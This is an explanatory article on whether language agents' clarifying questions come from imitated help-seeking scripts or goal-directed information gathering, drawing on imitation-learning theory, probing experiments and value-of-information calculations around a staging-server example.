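# Imitated Help-Seeking and Goal-Directed Information Gathering in Language Agents

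## How language agents ask for information, and the two explanations

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it reads observations, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Its actions include tool calls (commands that search the web, open a file or run code), edits to documents and messages to people. The loop needs ordinary software around the model, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a single turn. The harness gathers the context, the model reads it and names one tool, and the harness executes the call and appends the result. A reply that names no tool ends the task. Speaking to the user is a tool like navigation or handling objects, and the loop has no special rule for it.

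In the notation of *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), slightly expanded, the agent draws its next action as

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | o₀, …, oₜ₊₁, a₁, …, aₜ)

where the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the past actions, and π is the policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability. An action may be a piece of code or a question to the user. The formula lets a question depend on everything the agent has read, and leaves open which parts of that history it in fact depends on. Most of the disagreement about why agents ask concerns that dependence.

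Part of the reason an agent asks a question can lie outside the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides an agent's policy into the model's contribution and that of the scaffold (or harness), which covers prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found that three models kept repeating a question the user had already answered, at rates of 45 to 67%. The repetition stopped once the harness showed each agent its previous question.

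### The forms a request takes

An information request is any action whose main effect is to bring the agent information. This includes questions to the user, searches, file reads, diagnostic commands, calls to a help tool, and messages to other agents. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents that work in parallel can query one another, and each query has fields for the missing fact, what the agent already has, and the decision that depends on the reply. Requests don't have to be phrased as questions. The classification rules in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also count imperatives such as "send me the log". They separate out the requests that a company's policy requires a customer-service agent to make, such as identity checks and documented troubleshooting steps. These required requests reveal little about the agent, because its instructions already explain them.

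How an agent should ask depends on where the missing information is. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates questions about what the user intends from checks on the state of the world, and its prompt for the first kind forbids asking about anything a tool could retrieve. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) made a related distinction by asking a model the same question ten times and having a second model analyze the disagreements. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took office then. The model had the facts, but the question was unclear. Clarifying such questions sharply reduced the disagreement, but clarification did little when the model lacked a fact.

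Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work in actual use. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gathering diagnostics or test results in 21%, clarifying a vague request in 13%, asking for missing credentials or access in 12% and seeking approval in 11%.

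Not all of these are clearly requests for information. A request for approval may get the agent only permission, and some questions in *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents check with the user before acting, combined a request for permission with a request for facts. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) records 35 multiple-choice questions that a coding agent asked its human partner, 24 of which included an option to accept the work as it stood or to stop. Such questions may serve more to end the job than to inform the agent.

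### How training can produce requests

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. People often ask for clarification. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) opens with the example of someone who enters a room full of jackets, asks "What size is that jacket?" and hears "Which one?" To predict human conversation well, a model has to give such replies a high probability in such contexts, so pretraining alone can supply the request, its phrasing and its usual setting. But pretraining does not determine how often the finished assistant will ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators would have asked a question before answering at least 96% of a sample of vague queries, while Qwen3.5-27B, when not prompted to ask, did so on about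 2%.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing an input with the reply the developers want. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models also learn to call tools at this stage. If the demonstrated replies to ambiguous tasks are questions, the model will also respond to such tasks with questions, but it is harder to say what it has learned. Suppose every ambiguous task in the set is also short and vaguely phrased. A model that asks whenever a task is short and vague then fits the demonstrations as well as one that asks when it cannot tell what to do.

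Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, a function inspects the final state of the task and issues a single reward, so a question becomes more likely only if the attempts that contain it tend to end well. This encourages the model to ask when something is missing, but it can also encourage indiscriminate asking if the training tasks nearly always hide something and questions carry no penalty. Developers can also aim the reward at decisions about asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* uses reinforcement learning to train a small component, on top of a fixed language model, to choose questions whose answers will narrow down the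 candidates.

Any of the three training stages could produce either a habit of asking or a more selective tendency to ask, so an agent's training history does not by itself explain why it asks questions. Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns in the same document that Claude may ask needlessly or stop at the wrong moments.

### The staging-server question

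Suppose an engineer tells an agent to restart "the staging server", the machine where a team tests software before releasing it. The agent lists the company's machines and finds two with that label. It stops and asks, "I see two staging servers. Which one do you mean?" The engineer names one, and the agent restarts it.

One explanation is that the question came from a help-seeking script, a learned pattern that produces an information request when familiar cues appear, regardless of what the agent knows or what its goal requires. Support tickets and chat logs contain many exchanges in which a technician gets a vague instruction, finds two matching entries in a list, and asks "which one?" A model that has learned this sequence would produce the question just as readily if the engineer had given the machine's address three messages earlier, or if the job had been to restart every staging server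 in the company. The next section describes this kind of imitation formally.

The other explanation is goal-directed information gathering, in which the request depends on the agent's goal, what it already knows and what the answer could change. The agent has to restart the machine that the engineer has in mind, but it does not know which machine that is, and the reply will determine which command it issues. This is a knowledge gap, meaning something the agent does not know that bears on its choice of action. If the gap is closed or the goal changes, the agent should no longer ask the question. A later section calculates how much the answer is worth to the agent in this case.

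The wording of a request fits both explanations equally well. A fuller message would not help tell them apart, since technicians also write things like "I don't want to restart the wrong machine" in tickets. The two explanations also don't cover every possibility. An agent might follow a cached rule, which means it has learned to request information roughly when it is worth having, without working out its worth at the time.

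Real agents show some behaviour that seems to fit imitation and some that seems to fit goal-directed information gathering. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave coding agents software problems with important details missing. Claude Haiku used a rigid template of three questions whatever the problem, which looks like a clear case of following a script. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only for what they could not find there. Their behaviour is harder to interpret, because training could have instilled this as a routine too. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 also produced nearly identical questions for some problems, a sign of consistent training.

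Zavattari and colleagues studied a case similar to the staging-server story, except that only one item fits the request. The user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", there is exactly one such draft, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Four of the five model families in their main experiments did this on more than 80% of clear requests. Requesting information that is not needed is called over-asking. Acting without information that is needed is called under-asking. Such frequent over-asking shows that agents can ask this question when no information is missing, but not that the question is unrelated to the missing information when there really are two drafts.

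### Two kinds of evidence

A behavioural test changes the agent's situation and observes whether its requests change. In the staging-server case, an experimenter could delete one of the servers, put the right address earlier in the conversation, or change the task so that both machines need a restart. A script would keep producing the question as long as its cues remained, whereas an agent gathering information for a goal would stop asking. The comparison is more reliable the more closely the situations match in other respects. Zavattari and colleagues wrote pairs of requests with identical wording, in which only the contents of the workspace made one clear and the other ambiguous, and their software would not run if anything else differed. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) instead turns each task into an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute how much each hidden fact could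 change the best plan. It gives some of these facts a twin that has the same form but does not change the best plan. An agent looking for useful facts should seek the original fact but not its twin.

Tests like these work on any agent, including commercial ones whose internals are closed. But memorised examples and surface cues can produce the same score as the ability being tested, as van Duijn and colleagues point out for behavioural evidence in general. A script whose cue is "two matching entries in a list" would pass the test of deleting one server. Varying the situation in more ways rules out more scripts, but the evidence stays indirect. The agent should also really act during the test. In *DelegationBench*, every model asked the user less often when it carried out 48 tasks with tools than when it judged the same scenarios without acting.

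The other kind of evidence comes from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from these activations, such as whether the request is ambiguous. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes a weighted sum w·h + b of the activations h and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. Steering changes the activations along such a direction while the model is running, to test whether its behaviour changes. Zavattari and colleagues replaced h with h + (c − d·h)d, where d is the direction scaled to length one. This sets the component of h along d to a chosen value c and leaves the components perpendicular to d unchanged.

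A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A powerful enough probe may have learned to compute the property itself. The property may also be so closely tied to the prompt's text that almost any record of that text reveals it. Zavattari and colleagues found that a classifier with access only to the prompt's words and a few facts about its contents predicted one model's coming questions nearly as well as their probe did. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting what the model does next. The label "staging" appears twice in the agent's context, so its activations very likely contain some trace of two servers, whether or not that trace contributes to the question.

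For example, they trained one probe to detect whether the model was about to ask and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the second probe correctly read "clear" even in episodes where the model went on to ask. They then steered the model along each probe's direction. Strong steering along the about-to-ask direction turned 97% of 74 needless questions into direct actions, and milder steering turned 20%. Setting the ambiguity reading to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most one question. The model represented the request as clear, but this hardly affected its decision to ask. Such experiments require access to a model's weights, so most use small models on narrow tasks.

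### Usefulness and awareness

Whether a question helped is separate from what produced it. A scripted question gets the engineer the right restart when there really are two staging servers, and a well-aimed one can still draw a bad answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated users and collected 609 of the agents' questions. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. About one answer in eleven contradicted the task, and runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, against 0.29 for the others. On the same tasks, runs with a question scored higher than runs without one for four models and lower for five. Usefulness also depends on the user. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi tie the decision to ask to how much the user values speed over care and whether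 the request has one dominant reading. An engineer who means the same machine nine times out of ten may prefer an agent that guesses.

Whether an agent is conscious is also a separate question. Psychologists call it metacognition when a system monitors its own state, such as its uncertainty, and uses the result to control what it does next, for example by asking for help. An agent that asks because it has detected a gap in its knowledge would have this capacity, but van Duijn and colleagues note that it can in principle exist without any experience. Both explanations of the staging-server question concern what the request depends on, and either could be true of an agent that feels nothing when it lacks information.

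## Help-seeking learned by imitation

Let h be everything the agent has read and done so far, and let c(h) be a summary of h that keeps only certain cues, such as a vague instruction or two matching entries in a list. The agent follows a help-seeking script if

π(request | h) = g(c(h))

for some fixed function g. Two histories with the same cues then lead to the request equally often, even if one of them already contains the answer. The wording may vary, and the cues may be elaborate. But if c(h) were allowed to include everything the agent knows and everything its goal requires, any policy at all would fit the definition. A claim that an agent follows a script therefore only has content once it names the cues.

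Next-token training can produce such a policy because of what its loss measures. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the loss for a language agent that imitates recorded pairs of situations sᵢ and expert actions aᵢ:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

θ stands for the model's parameters. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum, token by token, over ordinary text. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to what the person did next. It has no term for whether the question helped, and the data don't show what would have followed a different action. If the presence of two matching entries already predicts "which one?" well, also representing why the person asked hardly lowers the loss further.

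### The imitation gap

The people who wrote the training text often knew things that the text leaves out. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a teacher's policy and a student's that results when the student sees less.

The gap follows from the loss in a few steps. Let o be what the learner sees, and let k be what the demonstrator knew and the record omits. Among the records that look like o, a share P(k | o) come from demonstrators with knowledge k, who choose action a with probability D(a | k, o). The learner's average loss at o is

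−Σₖ P(k | o) Σₐ D(a | k, o) log π(a | o) = −Σₐ p̄(a | o) log π(a | o)

where p̄(a | o) = Σₖ P(k | o) D(a | k, o) is the demonstrators' average behaviour. The right-hand side equals the entropy of p̄, which the learner cannot change, plus a measure of mismatch between p̄ and π that is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible imitator therefore has π = p̄. It averages the demonstrators' choices over whatever they knew and it cannot see.

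Suppose the training data hold 1,000 support records in which someone asks for a restart of "the staging server" and the server list shows two. In 300 of them, the technician did not know which machine was meant and asked. The other 700 technicians knew from a phone call that isn't in the record, and 350 restarted one machine while 350 restarted the other. All the records look alike until the technician responds, so an agent that clones the technicians' behavior asks with probability 0.3 and restarts each machine with probability 0.35.

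When the agent doesn't know which machine to restart, it guesses 70% of the time and so restarts the wrong one 35% of the time. These probabilities stay the same even if its memory file names the right machine, because no training record connects such a note with the technician's choice. The agent then asks a needless question 30% of the time and still restarts the wrong machine 35% of the time. In general, this clone over-asks at rate q and guesses at rate 1 − q, so changing the mix of demonstrators reduces one error only by increasing the other. Always choosing the most likely next token doesn't help either. If both restart commands begin with the same words, the agent then asks every time when q is above one half and never when q is below one half.

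More records of the same kind would not close the gap. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the loss that remains at the optimum equals the mutual information between the demonstrator's action and the hidden knowledge, given what the learner sees. In the staging-server records, this is about 1.58 bits per decision.

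Hossain and colleagues studied a form of training in which a language model learns from a copy of itself that can also read the solution to each mathematics problem. They cut failed attempts short and let both copies continue from the same point. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the copy with the solution reached the right answer in 77% of continuations and the copy without it in 37%. An unrelated solution gave no advantage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, concludes that giving the teacher information hidden from the student is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees at test time. It also points out that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that such training can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty. An agent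 that learns from fully informed teachers is like a clone with q close to zero, and will tend to ask for help too rarely.

The missing information seems to be the main cause of these failures. When *RAIL* (2026) gave learners in four simulated tasks the same information as their teachers, all four imitation methods it tested matched or approached the teacher's performance.

### Searches that no expert demonstrates

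The staging-server records contain some questions, but when every demonstrator is fully informed, the data contain no information gathering. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that runs from −N to N and has the goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see only i steps ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so it goes left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. A perfect imitator therefore steps left or right at random until it can see an end. A sensible searcher would pick either direction, keep going, and turn back if the goal was not there. With N = 10 and a view of one step, the searcher sees an end after 9 moves, while the imitator takes 81 on average.

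Later training on rewards may not correct a poor policy learned by imitation. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. One needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. The teacher always opens that door. Its imitator opens one of those three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never tries the code. Reinforcement learning would then have to undo this habit and find the code by chance.

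*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy that needs no rewards during training. The paper explains it with two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen before opening a door, for a penalty of 1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If listening always reveals the tiger and future rewards count in full, an agent that simply imitates the expert averages −45, while one that listens first gets 9.

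Their method first uses the doors the expert opens to infer what it values. The expert's behaviour doesn't show how large the penalty for listening is, so even in this method the value of a question comes from outside the demonstrations. The designer has to supply a prior, a probability distribution over the penalty for exploring. The method then computes the best policy for an agent that is unsure where the tiger is. The results depended heavily on the prior. When it made listening as valuable as the gold, the agent listened forever, and in a larger maze without such a prior, the agent began by choosing a door at random. The experiments also relied on a list of the situations in which exploring was allowed.

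### Causal confusion

Imitation can also fail when the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The model has mistaken an effect of the expert's action for its cause. A model that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on seeing the pedestrian.

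In an experiment with simulated driving, a policy that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one that could not, but it drove worse. It scored 145 on distance, against 269 for the other policy, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Predicting human actions well is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the reasons for them.

Help-desk records could easily contain a signal that results from asking a question, which a model could mistake for a reason to ask. Many ticket systems have a status such as "waiting for customer", which a technician sets when asking a question. A model that learned to ask whenever it saw this status would fit the records well, but it might ask again after the customer had replied if nobody had updated the status.

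*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and policies that repeat their previous action. Some researchers attribute the problem to a shift in the situations the learner encounters rather than to confusion about causes, but the paper describes it as unsolved either way. A gap in the agent's record explains the repeated questions that Zavattari and colleagues observed better than copying the previous action does, because the repetition stopped once the harness showed the agent its last question.

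As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of its inputs. They then ran the resulting policies to see which earned the most reward, or asked the expert about situations where the policies disagreed. Behavioural tests of information requests follow similar logic.

### Active strategies from passive data

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent trained by imitation can gather information for a goal. The agent faced five variables, A to E, connected by a network of causes and effects that changed in every episode. It had five steps to set variables and observe the effects. A cue then indicated one variable, and the agent had to make its value as high as possible. The expert set every variable in turn, worked out the network and chose the best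 action. The learner only copied recordings of the expert.

D never affected E in the training recordings, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test. The imitator still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the best ones more often than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had earlier produced the highest value of the target. It did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments or let it only watch, so its success depended on what its own experiments revealed. It also generalised less well when the training recordings covered 428 network structures instead of 1,277, and poorly when they covered 195.

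No imitation gap arose here because the expert began each episode knowing no more than the learner, and the recording contained everything that guided its actions. The result is therefore a fair counterexample to the claim that imitation can only produce behaviour that ignores information and goals. But the agent experimented by a fixed routine, starting at a random variable and taking the rest in order, which makes this part a script by the definition above. The agent was flexible only in how it used the results.

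A ten-variable version comes closer to selective information gathering. In each episode, a cue marked the five variables that mattered. The imitator learned to test each of these once and leave the others alone, even when the marked combination was absent from training. But it did not have to work out which variables mattered or whether an experiment was worth doing.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. In their game, a hidden rule rewarded objects that were unique in colour, shape or texture, and the model could alter objects to discover the rule. After four worked examples in which only two of these properties mattered, it could solve games that depended on the third. It managed this only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also picked the best of ten candidate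 prompts, and they found it important that the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in the same order.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that answered nearly every ambiguous question directly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly taught them to ask for clarification, but the accuracy of their final answers improved much less. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to ask for clarification without teaching it to make full use of the reply.

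### When context reveals what the demonstrator knew

The averaging formula weights each demonstrator's choice by P(k | o), so the averaging becomes harmless when the visible text reveals k. Suppose the phrase "same one as yesterday" appears in 90% of the records where the technician knew which machine to restart and in 10% of those where the technician did not. With q = 0.3 as before, a clone that learns to use this phrase asks in 4.5% of cases when it is present and in 79% when it is absent. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Shaking the foundations* that observations sometimes contain enough information to identify the task implicitly, which limits the harm done by hidden knowledge.

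However, the clue reflects only the technician's knowledge. An agent that reads "same one as yesterday" but has no record of yesterday will usually restart a machine without asking, and half of those restarts will be wrong. Imitation produces well-placed questions only when the agent lacks the same information the demonstrator lacked. This is the case when everything the demonstrator relied on is in the text the agent reads.

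An imitator's own actions can mislead it in a similar way. Ortega and colleagues describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is. A model of the expert's behaviour that cannot see the location θ picks each box half the time. If it then reads its own choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The correct prediction for outcome o treats the action a as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no evidence about θ:

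P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

The error arises because ordinary prediction uses P(θ | a) in place of P(θ). If the staging-server agent guessed a command, that command would then look, in its context, like one from someone who knew, and the agent would be less likely to check later. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proves that methods that also train on the learner's own attempts handle this better, because they learn to recover from bad early actions. Methods that used only recordings did worse on several control tasks when they had access to history. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the agent instead keeps an explicit belief about the hidden variable and updates it as it acts.

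Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed both the averaging and a way to avoid it in Llama 2 7B, an open language model. They first measured which trivia questions the model tended to get wrong. They then fine-tuned one copy on data in which the unfamiliar questions had the reply "I don't know", and another on data with the same number of such replies placed at random. The first copy said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The second copy said it at the same rate regardless of familiarity, as the averaging formula predicts. Saying "I don't know" is not asking for help, but the result shows that imitation can make a model's replies depend on what it knows, if the demonstrated replies already do.

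*When to Ask, When to Answer* reports something similar for questions. Its task was to identify which object a shopper meant. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were stock offers, such as offering to add an item to the cart. After the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate an ideal questioner, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. The prompt listed the candidate objects, and a clear request had only one, so counting them was enough to decide whether to ask. The paper also points out that this training is limited because its loss counts a needless question and a wrong answer as equal mistakes. The trained model's decisions therefore stay the same however large the penalty for asking is, unlike those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward that includes the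 penalty.

### Model questions and human questions

If models simply copied how people seek help, their questions should resemble people's. For *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues (2025) collected 3,564 posts and 38,205 comments from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for everyday questions. They had six families of models respond to the same posts, then used one of those models, OpenAI's o3, to sort all the questions by purpose, such as requesting information, checking an assumption or making a rhetorical point.

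In five of the six instruction-tuned models, the mix of purposes for asking questions differed significantly from the human mix. Some models asked far fewer questions than people did, while others concentrated on rhetorical questions and requests for information. Human requests were usually short and stood alone, whereas the models often put requests at the end of a long reply and used stock forms such as "Would you like to know more about…?" Instructing the models to imitate Reddit users made the mix less human for most of them. The models were fairly similar to one another, with no significant difference in 9 of 15 pairs.

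This counts against the simplest version of the imitation account, in which the model reproduces the questions people would ask in the same place, but it does not show that the models reason about what they need to know. Reddit commenters are only one of the groups whose writing goes into training, and a model that copied customer-service staff or the people who wrote its fine-tuning data would also differ from them. Closing offers in fixed wording look more like a script from another source than a response to a knowledge gap. Instruction tuning also changes how often models ask. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 asked for information and confirmation more often than the tuned versions, while for Llama 4 the tuned version asked more. Testing for reasoning would require changing what the model knows or needs, which Jung and colleagues did not do.

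### Tracing a request to its training data

Another approach is to look for the training examples behind a request. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates how the model's loss on an output z′ would change if training had left out an example z:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients ∇L show how training on each text would change the model's parameters, and H measures the curvature of the training loss around the parameters' final values. A large score means the example and the output would change the parameters in similar directions, after correcting for this curvature. H is too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

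Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the examples these methods select are the relevant ones. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Where the retrained model had lost the ability, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring examples came from the removed sentences. For phrases like "there are few cars", the share reached 86%. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", it was only 30%, though a plain keyword search found the removed sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%.

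Many of the other high-scoring examples gave indirect support. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that removing such indirect examples reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing random ones. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, on models much smaller than those in current agents. An agent that asks "Which one do you mean?" is probably drawing on an even wider range of text, including support tickets, conversations in shops and fiction.

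The choice of attribution method also affects the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they prefer.

Even a perfect method for tracing behaviour to training examples could show only that certain support tickets made "which one?" more likely. It could not show whether the model learned to ask whenever it sees two entries or only when it cannot tell which one is right. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Llama 2 learned from equal numbers of "I don't know" replies. Tracing the behaviour to those replies would give much the same result for both copies, yet only one copy's behaviour depended on what it knew. Lampinen and colleagues' agent likewise learned all its actions from recordings of an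 expert, but it still used its findings in networks that the recordings did not contain.

Changing the training data is more informative than ranking its examples by influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential fine-tuning examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses, and tracks how each change affects behaviour during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) alters training data to see how this affects the formation of particular circuits in the model. For information requests, a useful experiment would keep the number of questions in the data fixed and vary only whether the people asking already know the answer.

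## Information gathering that serves a goal

Judging whether an agent's questions depend on what it needs to know requires an independent measure of when a question is worth asking. One such measure from decision theory is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing an action after learning an answer instead of before. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and researchers now use it to decide when language agents should ask their users questions.

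### Calculating the value of an answer

Let θ be the fact the agent doesn't know, such as which server the engineer means. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possibility, and let U(θ, a) be the gain from action a when θ is the truth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of acting at once as

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its beliefs change from b to b_y, and it can then choose the action that is best under the new beliefs. The value of the answer is

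VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y | q, b) is the probability, by the agent's own lights, of hearing y. The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking.

In the staging-server case, suppose that restarting the right machine gains 5, restarting the wrong one loses 10, doing nothing gains 0, and asking a question loses 1 because it takes the engineer's time. If both machines are equally likely to be the right one, a guess yields 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 on average, so without an answer the agent should do nothing, and V(b) = 0. With a reliable answer, it restarts the right machine and gains 5. The answer is therefore worth 5, and asking leaves a net gain of 4.

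The result changes when one feature of the case changes:

| Situation | Best expected gain without the answer | Expected gain with it | Value of the answer | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both servers are equally likely | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The person asked does not know either | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Either server will do | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| A log makes one server 95% likely | 4.25 | 5 | 0.75 | No |

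A script whose cue is "two matching entries" asks in all four situations, because the server list is the same in each.

The last row covers only one value of p, the probability that the engineer means the likelier server. Restarting that server gains 15p − 10 on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. The answer is worth 5 up to that point and 15(1 − p) beyond it, which falls below the cost of asking when p passes 14/15, or about 93%. If an engineer means the same machine nine times out of ten, the agent should therefore still ask, because the answer is worth 1.5. If a wrong restart lost only 1, the answer would be worth 0.6 at the same odds, and the agent should guess.

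Unreliable answers are worth less. At even odds, an engineer who names the right machine 80% of the time gives an answer worth 2. An answer from one who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing because, although the agent would learn something from it, the agent would still do best to leave both machines alone.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) considers the agent's authorisation as well as its beliefs when calculating the value of a question. A question has no positive value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of any later action. On this account, asking for approval can be worthwhile even when the agent learns nothing new about the task, because the answer can give it permission to act.

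### Three conditions for a goal-directed request

The value of an answer depends on the gains U (the agent's goal), the beliefs b (its knowledge), and the link between possible answers and possible actions (what the answer could change). The three variations in the table each change one of these. A goal-directed request, as defined earlier, depends on all three, and it must change in the right direction when they do. If an agent asked more often the more it knew, its requests would depend on its knowledge, but it would not be gathering information for any purpose.

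An agent could meet the other two conditions and still ignore its goal. Suppose it asks which server the engineer has in mind whenever it doesn't know, then restarts the one the engineer names. If the engineer has said that any staging server will do, the agent still asks, even though the answer would change which server it restarts without improving the result.

The condition about the agent's own knowledge excludes an agent that requests information it already has. Such an agent would work like a form that requires a machine's address only when the job needs a particular machine and the person filling it in can supply an address that determines which command to run, but requires it even from a user who gave it a minute ago. The agent would respond correctly if an experimenter changed the task or the respondent, and would fail only when the address was already in its memory.

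An agent can also track a goal and a knowledge gap while ignoring what an answer could change. Such an agent stops asking once it has the address, or once either machine will do. But it also sends "which one?" to a colleague who has never heard of the job, and keeps asking after it has lost permission to restart anything. In both cases the gap is real, but no available answer would help the agent act.

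None of the conditions requires the agent to calculate anything. A cached rule could satisfy them in familiar situations, and the next section deals with such cases.

People's questions roughly follow the same pattern. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan et al., 2026) models the decision to ask using expected regret, the average loss from taking the action that seems best given current knowledge instead of the one that would be best with full knowledge. This equals the value of a perfect answer. In one experiment, 125 participants chose how to respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When there were many options, they asked for clarification more often if the customer's preference was uncertain. When there were few, uncertainty had no credible effect on how often they asked, and they more often listed everything instead.

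In the second experiment, 120 participants rated possible responses to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Their ratings for a clarifying question rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was some uncertainty about what to do, for example two cabinets instead of one. Adding a third cabinet or its equivalent didn't raise them further. Ratings rose by about 4.5 points when a mistake would be more harmful, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. So people responded much more to whether there was uncertainty than to how much there was, and somewhat to the stakes.

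### Reducing uncertainty and satisfying curiosity

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain instead, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q, b) H(b_y), where H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. At even odds, a reliable answer about the two servers provides one bit. If either server would do, asking which one the engineer had in mind still provides one bit, but the answer is worth nothing. An answer can also be valuable while providing little information. When one server is 95% likely, the answer provides only 0.29 bits, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be. But if the loss from a wrong restart rises from 10 to 100, the answer's value rises from 0.75 to 5, because guessing is no longer worthwhile.

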